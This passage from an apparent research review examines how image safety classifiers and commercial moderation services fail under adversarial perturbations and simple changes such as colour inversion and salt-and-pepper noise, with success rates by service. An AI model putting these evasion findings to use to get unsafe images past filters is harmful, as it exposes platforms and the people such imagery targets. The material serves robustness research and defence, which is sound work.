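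Wrongly flagging harmless images also matters, because someone could alter a harmless image so that a filter removes it, or send moderators so many false alarms that they miss real cases. Accidental changes such as compression or noise can cause both false alarms and missed harmful images, so tests of these changes should report both.

### The threshold and the false-alarm rate

If robustness is measured only by missed unsafe images, lowering the threshold for labeling an image "unsafe" is an easy way to improve the score. A classifier that labels every image "unsafe" misses no unsafe images under any attack, but it is useless because it also flags every safe one.

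Lowering a classifier's threshold can raise its robust accuracy without changing the model, but it also blocks more safe images. Suppose that 92 of 100 unsafe images score above 0.5, 80 score above 0.7 and 60 score above 0.9, and that an attack lowers every score by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier catches 80 images before the attack and 60 after it, a robust accuracy of 75% (60 of 80). With a threshold of 0.5, it catches 92 before and 80 after, or 87%. If the lower threshold raises the false-alarm rate (the share of safe images blocked) from 2% to 10%, a platform with a million safe uploads a day will block 100,000 of them instead of 20,000.

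A fair comparison of classifiers holds the false-alarm rate fixed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, and preferably the whole curve of one rate against the other. The paper is about tools that detect adversarial examples, but the same reasoning applies to classifiers that detect unsafe images. Two of the tools it tested could detect 70% of altered images only by also flagging 40% of ordinary ones.

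The same trade-off appears without any attack. In tests of hateful-image detection, Qu and colleagues found that Q16 missed 31% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones. GPT-4V looks much better if only misses are counted, since it missed 14%, but it wrongly flagged 43% of the safe images.

Researchers who test commercial services may have to set the threshold themselves. *Old Tricks, New Models* counted an image as unsafe if Amazon's service returned any moderation label, or if Google's service rated a relevant category "likely" or "very likely". A different rule would have given different success rates. The comparison of the three services used only pornographic images, so it doesn't show how many safe images each rule would block.

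### Pixel budgets and perceptual similarity

Every measure of robustness also depends on which changes count as acceptable. Qu and colleagues use a pixel budget of 0.01. *Old Tricks, New Models* instead uses a perceptual similarity score, MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity). For each image, it keeps the strongest tested version that meets a minimum score.

MS-SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, patch by patch, and repeats this at several lower resolutions. Identical images score 1. For contrast and structure, each patch contributes the factor

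$$\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the variances of the patch before and after the change, $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant, usually 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

The same change can break one limit and satisfy the other. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, which far exceeds the pixel budget. The audit's minimum MS-SSIM of 0.6 still allowed such images because most of each picture's structure remained. Brightening a whole image by 0.05 also exceeds the pixel budget but leaves the variances and covariance unchanged, so the factor above stays at 1.

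The reverse can happen on smooth surfaces. Suppose random noise moves every value in a perfectly even patch of sky up or down by 8/255, the limit in many studies of small photographs. The original patch has no variance, so the factor falls to about 0.48 at full resolution. The overall score falls less because the noise partly averages out at lower resolutions.

Neither limit tests whether people still recognise the picture. Inverting the colours reverses the sign of the covariance and pushes the factor towards −1 in any patch with visible detail, although a viewer can still tell what the image shows. The audit applied no similarity limit to colour inversion or to the search for the smallest successful intensity. In that search, Gaussian noise eventually changed the verdict on every flagged image, but some may have been unrecognisable by then.

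Carlini and colleagues call pixel budgets "highly limited" as a model of real attackers, but defend them as a useful exercise because a classifier that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail against more realistic changes. Passing such a test is weaker evidence, since a classifier that passes may still fail against those realistic changes.

### Was the attack strong enough?

Researchers would have to check every perturbation within the budget to know a classifier's worst-case accuracy. In practice, they run an attack and count how often it fails. An attack can fail because no allowed perturbation fools the classifier or because the search missed one that does. The resulting robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack overstates the classifier's robustness.

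A common cause of overstated robustness is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients don't lead the search to an adversarial example even though one exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how defences can cause it. Some include a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others change the image at random, so each gradient is correct only for one random draw. In very deep calculations, the gradient can also shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

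Several checks can reveal a weak attack. Most of them appear in both Athalye and colleagues' paper and Carlini and colleagues' guidelines:

- An attack with many steps should succeed at least as often as one with a single step. Otherwise the longer search is probably stuck.
- A larger budget should never help the defender, because it permits everything that a smaller one did.
- With a large enough budget, the attack should always succeed. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess.
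- A white-box attack should do better than a black-box one, since the attacker has strictly more information.
- Random search should not find adversarial examples where a gradient-based search found none.
- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. If it does, the search was stopping too early.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that an attack was strong. Carlini and colleagues warn that some useless defences would probably pass their whole checklist.

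*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct test. Researchers modify the defended model so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within the budget, then run their attack. An attack that doesn't find the example is too weak. The test would have flagged 11 of 13 weak evaluations from peer-reviewed papers.

These precautions matter when a classifier appears robust. In Qu and colleagues' test, the five conventional safety classifiers classified almost no images correctly under PGD, so a stronger attack could have lowered their accuracy only slightly further.

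### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner showed why this matters by testing a defence that blurs each image before classifying it, replacing each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 square. When they attacked the classifier without accounting for the blur, the defence corrected about 80% of the adversarial examples that had only just crossed the decision boundary. They then treated the blur as another layer of the network and computed the perturbation through both. The average perturbation needed to fool the system was no larger than without the defence.

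Other defences take more thought to break. One of them ran a network several times with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the defence still detected 60% of the altered images. They then optimised each perturbation to fool many random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the defence would have looked much stronger than it was. It did force them to use perturbations about five times as large on small colour photographs, but these were still invisible.

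Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated. They repeatedly found attacks whose loss did not track success, so the classifier could still correctly label even the image with the highest possible loss.

### APGD and AutoAttack

Automating attacks can remove some common mistakes. Croce and Hein identified two in ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD): a fixed step size and a loss that can stop giving useful gradients.

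Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps to explore the permitted range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. Each step also keeps part of the previous step's direction, which steadies the search while the steps are large. The user chooses only the total number of steps.

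The problem with the loss is easiest to see with two classes. If $s$ is the raw score for the correct label and $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$ its probability, the usual loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x(-\log p)=-(1-p)\,\nabla_x s.$$

At $s=20$, $1-p$ is about 0.000000002. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p$ to 1, so the calculated gradient can be exactly zero, in which case PGD does not move. Multiplying all raw scores by a large constant would cause this in any classifier without changing its verdicts. On one network that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with the usual loss and 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

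They therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the raw scores $z$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{m-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, $m$ is the highest score of any wrong label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss does not change.

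The formula needs at least three classes, and the targeted version that Croce and Hein use in their standard test needs four, so a classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" needs a different loss. The difference between the two raw scores is a natural choice, because PGD's sign-based steps don't depend on the size of the gradient.

AutoAttack combines four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy loss; APGD with the targeted DLR loss; FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation; and Square Attack, a random search that uses scores but no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

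Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on 49 published models without random components. For all but one model, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of them. One model kept 89.48% accuracy under one of the four attacks and 0% under another, so testing with a single attack can greatly overstate robustness. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test that does not replace adaptive attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.

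### Defences that failed

Published defences have repeatedly failed under stronger tests. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detection methods they examined, though some required larger perturbations. A year later, Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these seven completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on small photographs at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

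By 2020 nearly all new defences included some adaptive test, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen they selected, using only known techniques. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to an image make the output jump. Its original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on it, the best of the three gradient-based attacks lowered this to 32.34%, while Square Attack, a black-box attack that needs no gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. A black-box attack doing better than white-box ones is one of the warning signs of masked gradients.

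*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) also found that a newer defence had very little robustness, and warned that adaptive tests can contain bugs too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) calls the robustness of visual models a "still largely unsolved" problem. Given this record, a newly reported robust accuracy is best treated as provisional until other researchers have attacked the defence.

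### When people disagree about the label

All the measures that use a correct label assume that there is one. For UnsafeBench, two of the researchers labelled each image as safe, unsafe or not applicable, and a third settled disagreements. Qu and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, which they describe as moderate agreement. Fleiss' kappa compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

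$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}.$$

$\bar P$ is the share of pairs of annotators who gave an image the same label, and $\bar P_e$ is the share expected if they had assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. The final labels were 47% safe, 31% unsafe and 22% not applicable. If individual annotators used similar proportions, $\bar P_e$ is about 0.37, and a kappa of 0.47 implies a $\bar P$ of about 0.66. Two annotators would then have disagreed on roughly one image in three. Some disagreements were about images that Qu and colleagues later removed as not applicable, so agreement on the remaining images may be higher.

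Kappa measures agreement, so it can't tell us how many final labels are wrong. But even a modest error rate limits what a score can show. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, independently of the classifier's own mistakes, a classifier with true accuracy $a$ will appear to have an accuracy of

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e.$$

If 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 90%. Classifiers that are truly right 90% and 80% of the time score 82% and 74%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. A difference of two or three points on such a benchmark is weak evidence that one classifier is better.

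Label errors also affect robustness scores. If a harmless image is both labelled and classified as "unsafe", an attack that changes the verdict to "safe" counts as a success even though it corrects a mistake. Disputed images may also lie closer to the threshold, where verdicts change more easily. *Old Tricks, New Models* starts from each service's own verdicts instead of the labels, partly because earlier work had reported mislabelled images in UnsafeBench. Its success rates can still include attacks on harmless images that a service had wrongly flagged.

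Uncertain labels can't explain the largest effects, because when PGD changes nearly every verdict, it must also change those on clear-cut images. They probably don't explain much of any difference between real and generated images either, since kappa was similar for both, at 0.49 and 0.46. However, the annotators marked 29% of the generated images as not applicable, compared with 13% of the real ones, so removing unclear images changed the generated set more.

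## What tests of open classifiers found

In UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues found that a small optimised perturbation makes all five open safety classifiers they tested misclassify almost every image they had classified correctly. Studies with other images, perturbation budgets and attacks support this finding. It is less clear which classifier is weakest, or how much an attacker can do without access to the classifier's weights.

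### The UnsafeBench test

For each classifier, Qu and colleagues drew three random samples of 500 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They perturbed the images in four ways, always with ε = 0.01. Gaussian noise and FGSM took one step each, while PGD and DeepFool took up to 100 steps. The table shows the mean robust accuracy on real-world images.

| Classifier | Gaussian noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
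|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.002 | 0.170 | 0.417 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.507 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.413 |
| LAION NSFW detector | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 | 0.507 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.299 |

Under the same limit on the change to each input value, random noise changed at most about one verdict in a thousand, while PGD changed at least about 998 in a thousand. The linear argument predicts this gap.

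The result for noise applies only to very faint noise. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a paper on removing unwanted concepts from image generators, tested NudeNet on generated images with stronger Gaussian noise. NudeNet's confidence fell from 0.77 without noise to 0.68 at a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.51 at 0.10 and 0.25 at 0.15. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, a standard deviation of 0.15 means typical changes of about 38 steps out of 255, which are easily visible. These confidence scores don't show how many verdicts changed, but a drop that large would push many images below a threshold of 0.5.

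DeepFool left more verdicts unchanged than PGD did for every classifier, including 42% for the LAION detector. This is hard to interpret because DeepFool looks for the shortest way across the decision boundary, so it should need smaller changes than PGD. PGD found successful perturbations within the budget for nearly all images, so most of DeepFool's failures must have occurred because its search missed perturbations that existed.

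The step length may be one reason. For a linear score $f$ with gradient $g$, the smallest change that reaches the boundary under an L∞ limit moves each value by

$$\frac{|f|}{\lVert g\rVert_1},$$

where $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The formula in Qu and colleagues' appendix divides by $\lVert g\rVert_\infty$ instead, which is only the largest entry. With 150,528 equal weights, that step would be 150,528 times too long. This may be a misprint, but if the code used the same formula, the column understates what DeepFool can do.

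### Which images the test covered

The sampling also affects what the figures mean. Qu and colleagues treat sexual content as the only unsafe category that NudeNet covers. UnsafeBench has just 510 real-world images in that category, of which 352 are unsafe. NudeNet's F1-score on them, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, was 0.65. That implies at least 180 errors, so NudeNet classified at most about 330 of the images correctly.

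A sample of 500 correct images can't come from that category alone. Either NudeNet's samples were smaller, or they included images from other categories, most of which probably contain no nudity. In the second case, many of the attacks were attempts to change "safe" to "unsafe", which would not help someone evade a filter. The same problem arises for the Stable Diffusion filter.

This hardly matters for PGD. If at most one verdict in 500 survives the attack, the classifier must have labelled safe images unsafe and unsafe images safe, as long as the sample contained a fair number of each. The FGSM figures are less clear, because the results for safe and unsafe images may be very different.

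### Whether NudeNet is the weakest

Qu and colleagues conclude that NudeNet is the most vulnerable classifier, and that classifiers built on large pre-trained models are more robust than smaller ones trained from scratch. They rank the classifiers by the average column, where NudeNet comes last.

The noise column raises every average by about 0.25 but does not change the order. Without it, NudeNet would average 0.066 and the other classifiers between 0.217 and 0.343.

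NudeNet ranks low mostly because of its results under FGSM. The Stable Diffusion filter did worse under DeepFool, scoring 0.047 to NudeNet's 0.092. Under PGD, the classifiers differ by about one image in 500, which is too little to rank them meaningfully. An attacker who has the weights can choose PGD, and NudeNet is no weaker against it than the other four.

The four CLIP-based classifiers were more robust than NudeNet, at least to an attack that takes little compute. One FGSM step changed about 90% of NudeNet's classifications and 29% to 50% of those made by the CLIP-based classifiers. Sampling error for 500 images is around two percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference.

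The comparison between FGSM and PGD also shows how close the classifiers' scores are to linear under larger changes. If a score were exactly linear, FGSM would succeed whenever any perturbation within the budget could. When PGD succeeds on an image and FGSM fails, the score must therefore be nonlinear within a distance of 0.01. This happened for about 10% of NudeNet's images and for 50% to 71% of those given to the CLIP-based classifiers. NudeNet's score is thus closer to linear, and an attack on the CLIP-based classifiers has to recalculate its direction between steps.

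That recalculation takes little time. In *Evasion Attacks Against On-Device Violent Image Classification Deep Learning Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University, Shumilin (2025) timed several attacks on two small violence classifiers. FGSM took about 0.03 seconds per image, and Auto-PGD, the improved version of PGD, took about 4 seconds. CLIP is much larger than these classifiers, so it would take longer to attack on the same computer. Still, resistance to FGSM would mainly inconvenience someone who wanted to alter very many images.

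### Whether pre-training explains the difference

Even for FGSM, the test can't show that pre-training is what helped, because NudeNet lacks CLIP but also differs from the others in network design, training method and training images. Each classifier was tested on images it had labelled correctly, so NudeNet was tested on different images from the others, and these may have been closer to its threshold. Qu and colleagues also cite the higher scores of two vision-language classifiers, which rely on large pre-trained models too, but these differ from NudeNet in even more ways.

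Shumilin's results count somewhat against the explanation. Shumilin built both violence classifiers from networks already pre-trained on ImageNet, training them further on more than 5,000 violent and 5,000 non-violent images. They recognised 98% and 95% of violent images before any attack. A single FGSM step with ε = 0.015 changed the verdict to "non-violent" for 87% of violent images on one network and 100% on the other.

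Pre-training therefore does not always protect a classifier, even against the simplest attack. But the comparison is loose, because Shumilin's budget was 50% larger than Qu and colleagues', both networks had fewer than 10 million weights, and ImageNet is far smaller than CLIP's training set. Pre-training may still help at a larger scale. A direct test would train the same network with and without pre-training and attack both versions on the same images.

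### The LAION detector

The LAION detector has received the closest independent test. LAION used it to remove 176 million images, about 3% of LAION-5B, from the "research-safe" version of Re-LAION-5B. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, warn that someone could alter unsafe images to get them past the detector and into future versions of the dataset.

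Two experiments tested attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, on neutral and pornographic images from a public collection. In the first, the attack used the detector's CLIP encoder but not its decision layer, and changed each image to move its encoding towards those of images from the opposite class. In the second, the attack used the whole detector.

| Attack on the LAION detector | Safe images classified correctly | Unsafe images classified correctly |
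|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| With the encoder only | 13.1% | 28.2% |
| With the whole detector | 0% | 0% |

About 72% of the unsafe images passed even though the attack did not use the decision layer, so keeping that layer secret would give the detector little protection. The layer receives only the encoder's output, so it is unlikely to flag an unsafe image whose encoding resembles that of a landscape. A company that trains a private decision layer on a public CLIP encoder should expect a similar weakness, although this experiment tested only one decision layer.

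Croce and colleagues also replaced the trained layer with a rule that compared each new image with a small labelled collection and copied the label of the most similar one. With another ordinary CLIP encoder, this detector recognised 99.4% of unsafe images before the attack and 4.2% afterwards. For safe images, the figure fell from 95.4% to zero. The failure of two such different rules suggests that most of the weakness lies in the encoder. The attack and the second rule both depend on the similarity between encodings, so the attack suits that rule especially well and these results can't be used to rank the two detectors.

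The encoder-only attack was more successful at making safe images look unsafe than at making unsafe images look safe. Qu and colleagues' figures combine the two directions, so they can't show this difference.

The two studies agree about attacks with full access to the detector. Qu and colleagues reduced its robust accuracy to 0.1% with about a third of the budget, so a result of zero at 0.031 was to be expected. Croce and colleagues also report the two directions separately, use a different set of images and run a stronger search with 200 steps of Auto-PGD. Their percentages include the few images the detector misclassified before the attack, which changes the comparison by less than half a percentage point.

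### Attacks without the classifier's weights

In *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023) tested whether perturbations computed for ResNet-18, a common object-recognition network, would transfer to Yahoo's Open NSFW, an open classifier that Qu and colleagues did not study. They did not use Open NSFW's weights, although these are public.

The test used 50 sexually explicit images. Yahoo's classifier caught 84% of the originals, 56% after AutoAttack, 6% after Square Attack and 4% after Square Attack combined with blur. Four of the researchers agreed that every altered image was still recognisably explicit. The 6% is only three images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%, which is still far below 84%.

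Square Attack did better than AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack includes it. AutoAttack is designed to fool the network it runs on, here ResNet-18, and a perturbation that fools that network well may not transfer to others. The attacks may also have differed in strength, since the researchers tried various settings and chose ones that fooled the classifiers with little visible change. The result therefore doesn't show that Square Attack transfers better at a fixed budget.

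The same images also lowered the detection rates of four commercial services, by 2 to 76 percentage points depending on the service and the attack. According to the paper's introduction, over 60% of the altered images fully evaded detection, but in its table the five detectors missed 46% on average across the three attacks, compared with 12% of the originals.

Seong's 2023 master's thesis at the University of Texas at San Antonio, *Exploring the Vulnerability of the State-of-the-Art Content Moderation Image Classifiers*, examined the same problem for moderation services that detect pornography. Seong varied the strength of the attacks and combined them, and reported the weaknesses to the affected platforms.

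Shumilin's experiment shows that adversarial perturbations can transfer unpredictably between classifiers. With access to their weights, Auto-PGD fooled both violence classifiers on all 100 test images. The perturbations computed for the first classifier also fooled the second on 78% of the images, but those computed for the second fooled the first on only 36%. DeepFool's perturbations, which were much smaller, did not transfer. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar pattern with handwritten digits.

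An attacker can also work without a substitute network, using only the classifier's output labels. Shumilin tried HopSkipJump, which estimates the direction of the decision boundary from repeated "violent" or "non-violent" labels. At ε = 0.015, it succeeded on 34% of the images for one network and 77% for the other, and took about 330 seconds per image, roughly 80 times as long as Auto-PGD. Limiting the number of requests would slow this method further, but would not affect a perturbation prepared on another network.

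A perturbation that fools one of the four CLIP-based safety classifiers may also fool others. The closest evidence comes from *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for classifiers that detect AI-generated images. *RAID* applied perturbations made for each of seven detectors to the other six, and found that how well they transferred depended largely on the type of network. Perturbations made for one CLIP-based detector transferred strongly to others. These detectors do a different job, and the perturbation budgets were 16/255 and 32/255, several times larger than in UnsafeBench. But together with the encoder-only attack on the LAION detector, the result makes shared failures plausible. If Q16 and the LAION detector can fail on the same altered image, running both adds less security than testing them separately would suggest.

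### How far the results can be compared

The studies differ in the attacker's access and budget, and in which errors they count. The table shows the share of images still classified correctly under the strongest attack in each setting.

| Study and classifier | What the attack used | Limit on the change | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, five classifiers | All weights | 0.010 | 0% to 0.2%, safe and unsafe combined |
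| Croce and colleagues, LAION detector | All weights | 0.031 | 0% of safe, 0% of unsafe |
| Croce and colleagues, LAION detector | Encoder only | 0.031 | 13.1% of safe, 28.2% of unsafe |
| Shumilin, two violence classifiers | All weights | 0.015 | 0% of unsafe |
| Shumilin, two violence classifiers | Verdicts only | 0.015 | 66% and 23% of unsafe |
| Bethany and colleagues, Yahoo Open NSFW | A different network | Still recognisable to four reviewers | 4% of unsafe |

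Attacks with full access to the classifier have nearly the same outcome for every classifier tested, but results with less access vary so much that a figure for one classifier is a poor guide to another. Full access is a less realistic assumption when a platform has retrained an open classifier on its own data, because an attacker would have only the public version.

UnsafeBench tests classifiers against PGD at a single budget, ε = 0.01, which is too large to distinguish them. A classifier that failed at 0.002 and one that failed only at 0.009 would both score zero. To compare them, researchers would need to repeat the test at several smaller budgets or report the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

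Shumilin's figures suggest that the smallest successful changes can be well below 0.01. One attack fooled both violence classifiers on every image, and the largest change in each image averaged 0.006, or about 1.5 steps out of 255. DeepFool fooled one of them on 88% of the images, with the largest change averaging 0.002, or about half a step. Shumilin notes that rounding to whole steps could alter the success rates.

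Shumilin also tried two attacks that changed only around 150 values per image but could change each one by a large amount. They succeeded on 3% to 39% of the images, and the altered pixels were often easy to see. These classifiers were most vulnerable to tiny changes spread over the whole picture, as the linear argument would predict.

None of the five classifiers in UnsafeBench is newer than 2023, and none was trained to resist attacks. Four of them use encoders from the same family, so the five provide less independent evidence than five separate designs would. Their failure is weak evidence about newer classifiers with different encoders or training, but much stronger evidence about any new classifier that adds a small decision layer to an ordinary CLIP encoder.

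## Visible changes that people see through

Most of the attacks on open classifiers made changes too faint to notice. Someone trying to get a picture past a filter often doesn't need to hide the changes, because viewers who only care what the picture shows will accept a copy with visible noise or strange colours.

### Recognition instead of pixel distance

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, separate "indistinguishable" perturbations from "content-preserving" ones. After an indistinguishable perturbation, nobody can tell the altered picture from the original. A content-preserving perturbation can be as obvious as the attacker likes, as long as the picture still shows the same thing. They complain that researchers working on defences often assume attackers need stealth without describing an attacker who does.

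One example is a pirated broadcast of a boxing match. The pirate has to evade software that searches for copyrighted video, but viewers tolerate odd cropping or a wide border because they want to watch the fight. In another example, someone posts an intimate picture on social media to harass the person in it. The viewers are not helping this attacker, but the picture still only has to show the person clearly.

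A pixel budget does not describe visible changes that people see through. Colour inversion, for example, far exceeds the usual budgets, and a budget large enough to allow it would also let the attacker substitute a completely different picture.

Whether a change preserves a picture's content also depends on what the picture shows. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, reduced pictures to pure black and pure white. Politicians were still easy to recognise, but pornographic pictures lost much of what made them pornographic.

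No formula defines the set of all content-preserving changes, so researchers can't search it for the worst case as they do with a pixel budget. They can only test selected transformations, so the success rates they find are lower bounds on what an inventive person could achieve.

### Seven transformations and three commercial services

*Old Tricks, New Models* tried seven simple transformations on the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google, using about 600,000 queries. Three change the colours in a fixed way: greyscale, inversion and swapping the red, green and blue channels. The other four are two types of blur, Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise, all with adjustable strength.

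All three services received the same 1,000 pornographic images. The percentages below cover only the images that each service had flagged before the change.

| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged before any change | 962 | 985 | 912 |
| Passed in greyscale | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Passed with swapped colour channels | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed with inverted colours | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
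| Passed with salt-and-pepper noise, similarity of at least 0.6 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

The services differ most on colour inversion. Any moderation label counted as a flag, so Amazon's service must have returned no label for 423 of the inverted images.

Amazon's service probably did badly on inverted images because inversion reverses light and dark. Greyscale removes the hues and channel swapping replaces them, but both mostly preserve the pattern of light and dark, and the service handled both well. This explanation is unconfirmed because the audit was done without access to the model.

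Google's and OpenAI's services differ by less than two percentage points on inversion and on salt-and-pepper noise, a gap that chance could explain with samples of this size. Google's service flagged 73 more of the original images than OpenAI's did, so its percentages include some images that OpenAI's service missed. Those images are probably harder to classify, which would put Google's service at a slight disadvantage.

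Ordinary mistakes matter as much as some of the transformations. OpenAI's service passed 88 of the unaltered images, and converting them to greyscale got only 38 more through. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who must post one particular picture from one who can use any picture of a certain kind. A spammer who can use any pornographic picture may not have to alter one.

### Differences between kinds of content

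The audit also tested OpenAI's service on other material, and most of the success rates were much higher there.

| Images flagged by OpenAI's service | Greyscale | Swapped channels | Inverted colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 912 of 1,000 pornographic images | 4.2% | 1.3% | 8.1% |
| 704 of 3,010 images from UnsafeBench | 16.3% | 16.9% | 34.7% |
| 1,337 of 11,605 images from Hateful Memes | 13.6% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

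The UnsafeBench images covered sexual content, violence and self-harm, the three categories that the service can detect in pictures. Averaged over all the transformations, self-harm images were consistently the most likely to pass. Sexual images came next, and violent images were the least likely to pass at most of the similarity limits. The 704 flagged images were divided among the three categories, so at least one category had fewer than 235.

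Classifiers may do badly on self-harm because it is hard to recognise in the first place. When Qu and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, its F1-score was 0.59 for self-harm, 0.74 for violence and 0.85 for sexual content. A classifier probably has smaller margins on content that it classifies less accurately. But if this were the explanation, violent images should pass more often than sexual ones, and in the audit sexual images passed more often.

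Small margins could also explain part of the gap between the collections. The service flagged 91% of the pornographic images, which suggests that most of them were clear-cut. UnsafeBench mixes safe and unsafe pictures, so some of the 704 may have been safe images flagged by mistake. The success rates include any such images.

In the Hateful Memes collection, the hateful meaning often comes from the combination of a picture and a caption. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks for hate only in text, but the audit submitted each meme as an image. If the documentation is accurate, the service flagged the 1,337 memes for sexual content, violence or self-harm. In that case, the percentages show how stable those verdicts are on captioned pictures and are not evidence about hate.

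### How much damage the similarity limit allows

The results for salt-and-pepper noise depend on the minimum similarity score. A score of 0.6 sounds strict, but it allows a lot of damage.

Suppose that a patch of the original has variance $\sigma_x^2$ and that someone adds independent noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. The covariance between the two versions is then $\sigma_x^2$, and the variance of the noisy patch is $\sigma_x^2+\sigma_n^2$. Without the small constant, the contrast and structure factor in MS-SSIM becomes

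$$\frac{2\sigma_x^2}{2\sigma_x^2+\sigma_n^2}.$$

This equals 0.6 when $\sigma_n^2 = \tfrac{4}{3}\sigma_x^2$, which means the noise's standard deviation is about 15% larger than the picture's in that patch. Even stronger noise can give the same full score, because the full score also includes lower resolutions.

People can often make out a picture through noise of this strength if its meaning depends on large shapes, but small details, such as a wound or a symbol on a sleeve, may disappear. The paper describes greyscale and inverted images as recognisable, but reports no test in which viewers judged any of the altered images. The 30% to 46% for salt-and-pepper noise may therefore include an unknown share of pictures in which people would no longer recognise anything unsafe. This is much less of a concern for greyscale and channel swapping, because they leave the shapes intact.

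The audit searched for the weakest change that would alter each verdict, with no limit on how far the image could differ from the original. Gaussian noise eventually changed every verdict. A perfect classifier would produce the same result, because "safe" is the correct answer once noise has made the picture unrecognisable. To learn about robustness from this test, researchers would have to compare the noise level at which the verdict changes with the level at which people stop recognising the content.

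### Why strong noise works when faint noise does not

Faint Gaussian noise changed almost no verdicts in Qu and colleagues' test of conventional classifiers, while the visible noise in the audit changed many. The two results are compatible, but the linear argument explains only the first.

Visible noise can push a classifier's scores in one direction. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, NudeNet's confidence kept falling as the noise grew stronger. If real classifiers had linear scores, visible noise would mostly cancel out too and be nearly harmless.

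A score that curves can behave in this way. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent for each pixel value, the average score is approximately

$$s(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The random increases and decreases in the score cancel on average, but the curvature term remains. If that term is negative, noise lowers the average score. The term grows with the square of the noise's strength, so noise 15 times as strong has 225 times the effect.

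The approximation holds only for small changes, and NudeNet's confidence fell faster than linearly with the noise but more slowly than quadratically. Still, if we scale its drop of 0.09 at a standard deviation of 0.05 by the square law, the drop at 0.01 is about 0.004, so only images very close to the threshold would change their label. This is consistent with what Qu and colleagues observed.

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues examined the edge-detecting first layer of Yahoo's Open NSFW classifier. Noise and blur both made edges much less distinct, noise by adding fine detail everywhere and blur by smoothing the real edges away. This suggests that strong noise and blur leave the later layers with less information about edges, regardless of the gradient's direction.

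### Painted style and grid layouts

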